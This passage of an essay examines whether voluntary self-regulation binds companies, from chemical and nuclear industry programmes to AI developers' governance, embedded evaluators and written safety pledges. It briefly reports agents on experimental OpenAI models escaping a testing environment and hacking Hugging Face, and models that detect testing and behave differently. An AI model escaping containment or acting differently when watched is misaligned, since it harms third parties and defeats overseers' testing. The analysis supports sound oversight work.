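A fair comparison of plants has to account for what each one makes and how much. King and Lenox first weighted each chemical according to the smallest spill that companies must report by law. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its industry and number of employees, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

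Members were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Neither test found any evidence that membership helped.

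The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so the programme could still have looked like a success to anyone who did not compare its members with the rest of the industry. Lenox attributed the fall mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). After 1990, members kept improving at about their earlier rate, while the rest of the industry began improving faster.

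King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. Membership gave a company some protection after an accident, because it could show that it had followed accepted practice. Companies with the most to hide benefit most from that protection, and once they have it, they have less reason to make an effort. In the earlier decision rule, c ≤ pA + m, an unenforced pledge adds almost nothing to the expected penalty pA, and may reduce it by making critics less suspicious of those who sign.

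This explanation is plausible, but emissions data cannot show why a company failed to improve. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would make them look dirtier in 1990 than they were. The programme also covered more than toxic emissions. Jennifer Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002) describes interviews at 16 mid-sized members, nearly all of which had become more involved with local communities and stricter with the firms that transported their chemicals. Inside the plants, responses varied widely. Some managers only wrote down what they already did, while others spent heavily on the programme and spoke of a new way of thinking. They all had the same code, so something else must have caused the difference, perhaps the managers' own values or pressure from customers and neighbours.

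### Did membership make pollution worse?

As with the IMF's Article VIII, the effect of joining Responsible Care is hard to separate from differences in who joins. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that would push a company to join without directly changing pollution at the plant being studied. For example, if strict local rules force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for Dow. If Dow then joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana.

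Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution at all plants in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel three to four years of that decline.

The method fails if what Dow learns in New Jersey also helps it reduce pollution in Louisiana. The size of the effect also depends on the details of the analysis. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the paper, found no average effect in most of its tests and an increase of 7–9% in air pollution per employee in several others. The early programme therefore probably did not reduce pollution, but the evidence that it increased pollution is weaker.

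Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used a similar method to study accidents and found that membership did make them less likely. One possible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while a slow leak of solvent does neither. A company that cares only about profit would then put more effort into the code's safety rules than into its pollution rules. But the result depends on the assumption that regulatory pressure over pollution does not itself make plants safer, which is open to question.

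### Expulsion and outside checks

If bad companies join self-regulation programmes because nobody will expel them, programmes that do expel members should attract better companies. Lenox and Nash tested this in 2003 with more than 4,000 companies in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries, which had four self-regulation programmes between them. At least one programme tended to attract dirtier companies, and another tended to attract cleaner ones. Lenox (2003) explains in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that the programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members who did not comply.

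Four programmes are too few to show that expulsion caused the difference. A programme whose members are mostly clean also loses less by expelling the rest, so the good membership may have come first. Still, the chemical industry itself contains a useful contrast, since chemical distributors set up their own programme in 1991 and, according to Nash, it became much stricter.

| Around 2000 | Chemical manufacturers | Chemical distributors |
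|---|---|---|
| Outside check of management practices | optional; about half had had one | compulsory every three years |
| Who carried it out | a hired consultant, with industry managers and local people | an independent auditing company |
| Memberships ended for non-compliance | none, according to the association | at least 12 |

The distributors were probably no more virtuous than the manufacturers. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check how distributors handled their products, and distributors, tired of undergoing a different inspection for each supplier, preferred a single audit that all their suppliers would accept. A distributor without one risked losing business with companies that could buy and sell elsewhere. Manufacturers faced no such penalty from their trading partners until 1999, when Ford and General Motors began to require certified environmental management from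 their suppliers.

Trade associations have less power of their own. Competition law limits the penalties that rivals can impose on one another, and a company that dislikes the rules can leave. An association that depends on membership fees also has a reason not to drive members out.

Responsible Care eventually became stricter too. From 2005 it required independent certification of every member, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King later said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that his research with Lenox had helped the programme achieve its promise. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is consistent with his original argument that the programme's leniency was the problem.

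### When a regulator is nearby

The chemical studies mostly compare companies that promised to regulate themselves with companies that did not. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked which companies keep such a promise. They studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to police themselves under an Environmental Protection Agency policy that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations.

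Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made those commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through.

Short and Toffel think that companies have some moral motivation to regulate themselves, and that regulators can support or undermine it. This may explain why surveillance helps and threats do not. A manager who volunteers may come to see compliance as the company's own project, while one who signs under threat may do only enough to make the threat go away. Surveillance of competitors may help by assuring a willing company that its rivals won't profit by cheating.

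But screening could also explain the finding about threats. Companies that promise only when threatened are probably less committed already, so they would break more promises even if the threat didn't affect anyone's motives. To separate the two explanations, regulators would have to threaten companies at random. The finding about poor compliers more clearly implies that self-regulation works least well on the companies whose conduct most needs to change. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

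### The nuclear operators' institute

The usual example of self-regulation that works is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American electricity companies founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The title of Joseph Rees's classic account, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the companies' position after the meltdown. Another accident anywhere in the country could turn the public against nuclear power and ruin them all, so each had a strong interest in how the others ran their plants.

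INPO's system has several parts:

- Teams that include experienced staff from other companies visit each plant for about two weeks and watch people work. They know what a badly run control room looks like, and can tell when a plant has tidied up for the visit.
- INPO gives the plant a rating from 1 to 5 and keeps it from the public, so that staff will speak openly.
- Chief executives hear the ratings at a private annual meeting. A bad result embarrasses an executive in front of the people whose opinion he probably values most.
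- The companies' mutual insurer requires membership of INPO and takes its ratings into account when setting premiums.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, can fine a plant or close it.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at a reactor, fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. Rees gave INPO much of the credit for the industry's improvement. That is hard to test because every company with a nuclear plant joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Researchers studying Responsible Care could compare its members with companies outside the programme.

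The history of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, suggests that pressure from peers had limits. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting enough change. In March 1987 the regulator closed it after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. With the plant closed and earning no money, INPO told the owner's directors that senior management was at fault, and the two top executives soon left.

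King and Lenox also stress the regulator's role. They report that INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO could use fairly gentle methods because the commission might step in if a company ignored them.

It also helped that there were only a few dozen companies, which made a laggard easier to notice. Most were local monopolies that could usually recover the cost of safety from their customers, so a careful company did not lose business to a careless one. This protection from competition may matter less than it seems. From the late 1990s, many American reactors passed to owners that sold electricity in competitive markets. Catherine Hausman compared plants before and after such sales in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) and found no sign that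 safety had become worse. Competition gave owners a strong reason to keep their reactors running, and safety problems often force a reactor to stop.

INPO membership was therefore voluntary only in the sense that no law required it. A company that refused to join would have had trouble insuring its plant and could have expected close attention from the regulator. In the decision rule, the inspections raised p, the insurer and regulator raised A, and regulated prices lowered c. Rees's account of a shared sense of responsibility in the industry suggests that professional pride may well have raised m. Because all of these changed together, we cannot tell from INPO's success how much any one of them contributed.

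### Pledges by chief executives and banks

If companies had strong moral dispositions, a sincere public promise should change what they do even when nobody enforces it. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement in which more than 180 of them committed to workers, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders.

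Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked companies that had signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on corporate purpose who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said that the board had not voted on it. American boards normally vote on major changes, so this would be surprising if the statement marked a major change of purpose. Their later paper, *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), covers the corporate documents of more than 130 public companies that had signed. Many had revised their governance guidelines in the two years after signing, but the revisions generally did not improve the position of anyone except shareholders. Companies also continued to tie directors' pay to the share price. When shareholders proposed steps to put the statement into practice, most of the companies replied that it required no such changes.

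This is strong evidence that signing did not constrain companies through their formal rules, but weaker evidence about how they treated people. A company can raise wages without rewriting its guidelines, and one that already treated its workers well had nothing to change. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, by Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal, examined conduct and found that signatories had broken environmental and labour laws more often than other companies in the same industries. Most of those violations predate the statement, so they don't measure the effect of signing. They do suggest that the statement was a poor screen for good character, as Responsible Care was.

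A more recent case is the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, founded in 2021, which asked member banks to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. In *Business as Usual* (2024), Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez studied loans in 19 European countries. Banks that made climate commitments tended to be large and to have already lent heavily to polluting industries. They cut lending to the sectors they had targeted, but banks without commitments cut lending to those sectors about as much. The committed banks' borrowers were no more likely to set their own climate targets.

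The biggest American banks left the alliance around the start of 2025, when Republican politicians were attacking such agreements and Donald Trump was about to return to office. The alliance closed later that year. Membership had become riskier for these banks and leaving safer, so their departure is what one would expect if they had stayed mainly to avoid a penalty. A bank could still have kept its climate policy after leaving, so the departures alone don't prove that any bank had abandoned its promise.

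### Executives' private conduct

In *Executives' "Off-the-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk* (2015), Robert Davidson, Aiyesha Dey and Abbie Smith looked for evidence of character in executives' private lives instead of their companies' promises. They recorded whether chief executives and finance chiefs had a legal record, which could include anything from traffic offences to domestic violence, and whether they owned very expensive cars, boats or houses. They then compared companies that US authorities had accused of accounting fraud with similar companies that had not been accused.

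Executives with a legal record were more likely to have committed fraud. Executives with expensive tastes were not, but when one was chief executive, other people in the company were more likely to commit fraud and honest accounting errors were more common. These chief executives were also more likely to appoint a finance chief with similar tastes, and their boards tended to monitor management less closely over time. If executives' character does affect their companies, it may do so largely through whom they hire and what they tolerate in others.

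John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Gonzalo Maturana found a similar result in *Personal Infidelity and Professional Conduct in 4 Settings* (2019), using leaked data from a website for people seeking affairs. Companies whose chief executive or chief financial officer had used the site were more than twice as likely to engage in misconduct.

These studies show that private and corporate misconduct go together, but not why. A speeding conviction may reveal a taste for risk rather than a lack of scruples, which would be a different problem. Researchers see only the frauds that authorities discovered. A board that wants aggressive accounting may also look for an executive who will provide it, in which case the executive's character partly reflects the company's.

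One way to separate an executive's influence from the company's is to follow executives who change jobs. Scott Dyreng, Michelle Hanlon and Edward Maydew tracked 908 executives in *The Effects of Executives on Corporate Tax Avoidance* (2010) and found that individual executives made a substantial difference to how much tax their companies paid. Since much tax avoidance is legal and profitable, a company that does less of it may be showing restraint in the strict sense, or its finance chief may just be less skilful.

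But companies don't hire at random, so a manager who takes a similar approach at two companies may have been chosen for it. In *Managers with and without Style* (2013), Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce therefore looked at chief executives who left for reasons outside the board's control, such as sudden death. Company policies on matters such as investment and debt changed no more than usual after these departures, but they did after the board had forced a chief executive out. This suggests that boards often decide on a new direction and then find a person to suit it. Nobody has shown that the same is true of ethical conduct, but if it is, a principled chief executive protects the public only while the board wants a principled company.

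## Who can block or punish an AI company

An insurer and a regulator backed the nuclear operators' institute's inspectors. An AI company's safety promises have less backing, so customers, staff, investors, journalists or politicians would have to impose much of the penalty for breaking one. A group can do this only if it notices the breach, can take away something the company values, and prefers restraint to speed.

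### What each audience can see and withdraw

The table gives a rough judgement of the main audiences.

| Audience | What it can see | What it can withdraw | What it gains from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | how released models behave; published tests | their spending | mostly speed, though businesses also want reliability |
| Staff | much of what happens inside | their labour, which rivals want | both: many own shares, and some joined to make AI safe |
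| Investors | accounts and private briefings | new money, and votes if they have them | mostly speed, unless a disaster would sink the company |
| Press | published documents and leaks | nothing directly | either, since both make news |
| Legislators | testimony and legally required reports | legal permission and public contracts | both economic growth and public safety |

Customers can leave quickly, but they may be more likely to leave over quality than over safety. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. The commentator Mowshowitz called this poor growth by the company's standards and blamed it largely on models that had fallen behind its rivals' in practical use (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

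The people a careless company harms may not be its customers. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, but most ChatGPT users lost nothing.

Politicians have reasons both to let AI companies move quickly and to restrain them. California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it connected to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, still sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November.

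### Costly signals from AI developers

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied Fearon's ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In their account, a developer ties its hands when it publicly commits to testing its models, and sinks costs when, for example, it pays for large testing facilities. The paper added two kinds of signal. *Instalment costs* fall due over time, like the cost of continuing verification. *Reducible costs* come up front, but the company can earn them back, for instance if research on how models work also improves the product.

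In one of the paper's examples, Anthropic held back its Claude chatbot until another company had released a similarly capable one. Imbrie and his co-authors counted the lost revenue as an instalment cost. They contrasted the delay with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off among OpenAI's rivals.

A delay like this is a fairly strong signal, because an early lead is valuable. But outsiders may not be able to tell whether the company chose to wait or the product wasn't ready. The lost revenue, like money already spent, helps outsiders judge the company's disposition more than it constrains what the company does later. A public promise to test models could constrain the company later, if one of the audiences in the table would punish it for breaking the promise.

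Toner was a director of OpenAI at the time. Sam Altman, its chief executive, reproached her for a paper that he thought criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. A few weeks later, she voted to dismiss him.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. When it set up a profit-making subsidiary in 2019, the non-profit's board kept control. Unusually for a company, the directors' formal duty was to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not to investors. They chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

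On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within three days Microsoft had offered him a job, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him there unless the board resigned. One signatory, Ilya Sutskever, was among the four directors who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of those four directors left the board.

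Some people conclude that the board's veto was always weak. The directors could hire and fire the chief executive, but the researchers could leave and Microsoft supplied the computing power. Staff also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. In selectorate theory, the directors were the formal selectorate, but Altman's winning coalition turned out to be his staff and Microsoft.

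Others think the board had real power and used it badly. It gave staff almost no evidence, told Microsoft only minutes in advance and had no permanent successor ready. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their authority but had rushed, without holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Toner later said they had kept the plan secret because Altman would have done everything he could to undermine them. If she was right, the board's weakness caused part of its bad preparation.

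Both views are partly right. The board's poor preparation probably explains why nearly all the staff turned against it in one weekend. If the board had published its evidence, it might have kept many of them on its side. But it would still have needed the staff's consent, a requirement that no company document mentioned.

The crisis is weaker evidence about whether a board could stop a dangerous release. WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Staff who would leave to follow a popular chief executive might well accept a three-month delay to one model, because it would affect them much less.

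### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI later wanted to make its subsidiary a more conventional company, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, could have blocked the change. In October 2025 the subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a *public benefit corporation*, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft received about 27%.

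In return for not objecting, California obtained concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Together, the two states' conditions included these:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee can stop a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
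- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.

The committee is a veto player in the strict sense, because it can block an individual release. But its members come from the Foundation's board, and initially all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. A second vote adds little protection if the voters think alike, as the earlier example of three bodies showed.

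The attorneys general had the most leverage while OpenAI still needed their consent. When California Attorney General Bonta sued in November 2026, he relied on general state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which apply equally to companies without a non-profit parent. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company it is supposed to oversee.

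Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. If Bonta wins, the state will have acted fully as an enforcer.

He also calls OpenAI's public assurances about safety deceptive. If a court agreed, companies would face a higher penalty for false promises, even ones no law required them to make, but they would also have a reason to promise less.

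### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. It gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to choose some of its directors, through a special class of share. The Trust's five trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they choose new trustees in consultation with Anthropic. The original plan let the trustees elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The Trust's appointees became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

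The Trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It can only choose directors who might do so. Its power therefore works more slowly than that of OpenAI's committee, which can act on a single release.

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, made public in October 2026, showed that the Trust's majority was less secure than it sounded. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a board of seven. The Trust chooses three directors and the other shareholders choose three, with Anthropic's seven co-founders holding 50.1% of the votes for the shareholders' seats. The Trust also nominates the seventh director, but a board committee that the founders are likely to control must consent to that person's appointment or removal. If the two groups of three disagreed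 about replacing Amodei, the seventh director, whom the founders had probably accepted, would cast the deciding vote.

Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. They could do so by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to defeat their board in November 2023.

Trustees gain nothing from a higher share price, so their interests differ from management's. It is harder to say whether their judgement also differs, and the Trust has had no public test like OpenAI's. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

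Founder control protects Anthropic from investors who want it to move faster, but it also protects the founders from anyone who wants more restraint than they do. The smaller the penalty others can impose on the founders, the more their restraint depends on their own moral cost, m, in the decision rule c ≤ pA + m.

### Partners and computing contracts

Large technology companies have invested in AI developers and sell them computing power. These investors can have little formal power. Anthropic, for example, has a class of shares, meant mainly for strategic partners, that carries no general voting rights. But a major supplier of chips or data centres could do a developer great harm by cutting it off, because the developer could then hardly train its next model.

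Suppliers have little reason to use this power to restrain a developer, since they earn more as it grows. Their contracts may even discourage restraint. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing revealed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would come to about $3.5 billion a month. During a pause, the company would still earn money from existing models, but it would owe these payments even if it released no new model. Such contracts raise c, the cost of holding back.

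### Staff and embedded evaluators

Staff know more about an AI company than any other audience and are hard to replace. In 2023 OpenAI's employees used this power to bring back a chief executive, and staff could in principle use it to demand caution. In July 2026 AI staff published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and in September Amodei called for slower development in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay also followed the Hugging Face attack and public warnings from researchers who had left Anthropic, so the letter may not have prompted it. A letter is also a weaker threat than a credible plan to leave, which OpenAI's staff had in 2023.

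Employees who speak up can lose their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three people who had worked on safety. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to talk. If they are, outsiders are less likely to learn of a breach.

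In his essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Until recently, outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

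Agreeing on the details took longer. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Ten days later, Anthropic announced its terms with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, on 16 November, the day California sued it. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo Research's at OpenAI.

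| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | six people | six people for four months |
| Access | similar to the company's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | selected models, training data and monitoring systems; must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it has not pre-approved |
| Publication | no company veto; narrow redactions that METR can publicly challenge | confidential details can be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
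| What staff tell evaluators | METR has sought private interviews | usable only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

The terms for METR come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and most of the terms for Apollo come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's programme because nobody had forced the company to start it, but he thought it fell short of Altman's promise. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI said it expected to deepen the arrangements over time, and tied them to the White House accord, a voluntary agreement from September.

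Independence is also a problem, because the companies choose their evaluators. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic's first evaluator was Accenture, which Anthropic pays and already runs a joint business group with. METR has fewer commercial ties, but Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's staff were too close to Anthropic socially and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had.

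Gyges is right that METR has no authority of its own. In the decision rule, evaluators raise p, the chance that somebody sees a breach, but others must impose the penalty A. If A is 8, raising p from 0.2 to 0.6 raises the expected penalty from 1.6 to 4.8. If A is only 1, the expected penalty rises from 0.2 to 0.6, which would rarely change a decision.

Still, the power to revoke access is less useful to a company than it looks. If Anthropic expelled METR after a critical report, outsiders would notice and infer why. OpenAI would attract less attention if it let a pilot expire. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, and the one for Transluce, another of the four organisations, lasts only six weeks.

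### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic listed its shares in the autumn of 2026. A listed company must regularly publish its accounts and main risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them, so a false statement about safety becomes riskier for the company. The listing also makes it easier to sue directors who neglect the company's public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a private public benefit corporation need 2% of the shares to bring such a case, but in a listed one, shares worth $2 million are enough. At Anthropic's expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% would be $30 billion.

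Shareholder lawsuits may not restrain an AI company's directors much. Members of the public cannot bring them unless they own shares, and the law protects directors who make an informed, disinterested decision that a sensible person could have made.

Anthropic warned investors in a filing that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. Someone who bought shares after that warning would find it harder to complain about a delay. But Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry did too.

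A stock market listing also makes it easier for employees to sell their shares. After selling, they lose less if they resign or speak publicly. Employees who still hold shares can see the price fall on the day of a delay.

Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares. Anthropic will probably spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it spends billions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). If it needs to raise more money, a low share price will make that more expensive, so these investors could still make restraint expensive for the company.

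## Whether AI companies keep their written safety pledges

Customers, staff and investors can punish a broken promise only if they can tell that the company broke it. AI companies have put many safety promises in writing since 2023, some to governments and some in their own policies. Researchers have scored several sets of these promises, but the scores mostly measure what companies choose to publish. We learn more from what companies did with their promises when keeping them would have hurt their business.

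### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect their *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run.

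*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

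The average was about 52%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9% instead. That can't be right, because no company met more than two of the three indicators, so five companies could have brought the average to 21% at most.)

These scores measure what companies disclose, not what they do. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments. Suppose one company does 27 of the 30 scored actions but documents only 12, while another does 18 and documents them all. The first scores 40% and the second 60%. Security is especially hard to score this way, because a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief.

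Some points were also easy to get. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Half of the companies made no audio or image models and so passed most of the tests on labelling AI-generated content by default. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The July 2023 promises covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company could have kept them for a while without doing anything.

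The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September ones about 45%. The first group's two extra months to change under the commitments are a poor explanation for a difference that large. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments better, which would suggest screening rather than constraint.

One early signatory, Inflection, scored 37%, the same as four of the companies that signed in September. The other six early signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and averaged 74%. Company size or Forum membership may therefore matter more than the date of signing, though a single exception is weak evidence. To find out whether the commitments changed anything, researchers would need scores from before July 2023 and scores for similar companies that never signed.

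### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise. Each agreed to publish by the next summit, in February 2025, a *frontier safety framework* stating which model capabilities would trigger which safeguards. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Four more companies joined later.

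Well after the deadline, Lily Stelling and colleagues found twelve published frameworks, which they assessed in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best practice from every framework would have reached only 52%. Few companies had said what level of capability would make them stop developing a model, and without that threshold the promise they made in Seoul to stop is hard to break.

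The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades companies more broadly. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to control systems more capable than people.

It can be hard to establish whether a company has broken a pledge, as a dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows. Google made the model available in March 2025 but did not publish its safety documentation until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and it had labelled the March version experimental. The two sides roughly agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether the March version counted as a release.

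Better disclosure would help with disputes like this, but it has limits. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that some recent models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. A company could therefore publish every result honestly and still give a false impression of how safe its model is.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company said the policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In the 2024 version, it described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

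Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the promise much narrower. Anthropic would delay a dangerous model only while it believed it had a "significant lead" over its competitors. Many of the stricter safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry instead of commitments Anthropic would keep alone.

Anthropic gave several reasons. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Tests often could not show whether a model had become dangerous, which made it harder to persuade governments to act. American politics had also turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the highest security standards without help. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense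 if competitors were "blazing ahead".

In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. In the decision rule, regular reports raise p, the chance that somebody notices a breach, but the company had also removed the promise that would have been most burdensome to keep.

Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, welcomed the greater openness but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, without any single moment that raised alarm. Other critics objected that a promise to pause was meant to apply precisely when rivals were pressing ahead. Competition was no surprise in 2023, and Anthropic had hoped other companies would copy its policy. If Anthropic gave up the promise when competition intensified, a rival that had relied on it would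 have been wrong to do so.

Anthropic had also relaxed its policy earlier, in May 2025. Days before it first applied its third level of safeguards to a new model, it dropped the requirement that this level protect model weights from sophisticated insiders.

A company usually loses less public support by rewriting a promise than by breaking it. In the survey experiments, a president who explained a retreat by citing new information lost less approval, and a company that publishes its reasons for a new policy may be treated the same way. Some revisions deserve this leniency, because nobody in 2023 knew how hard it would be to test for dangerous abilities, and a company that never updated its policy would end up following bad rules.

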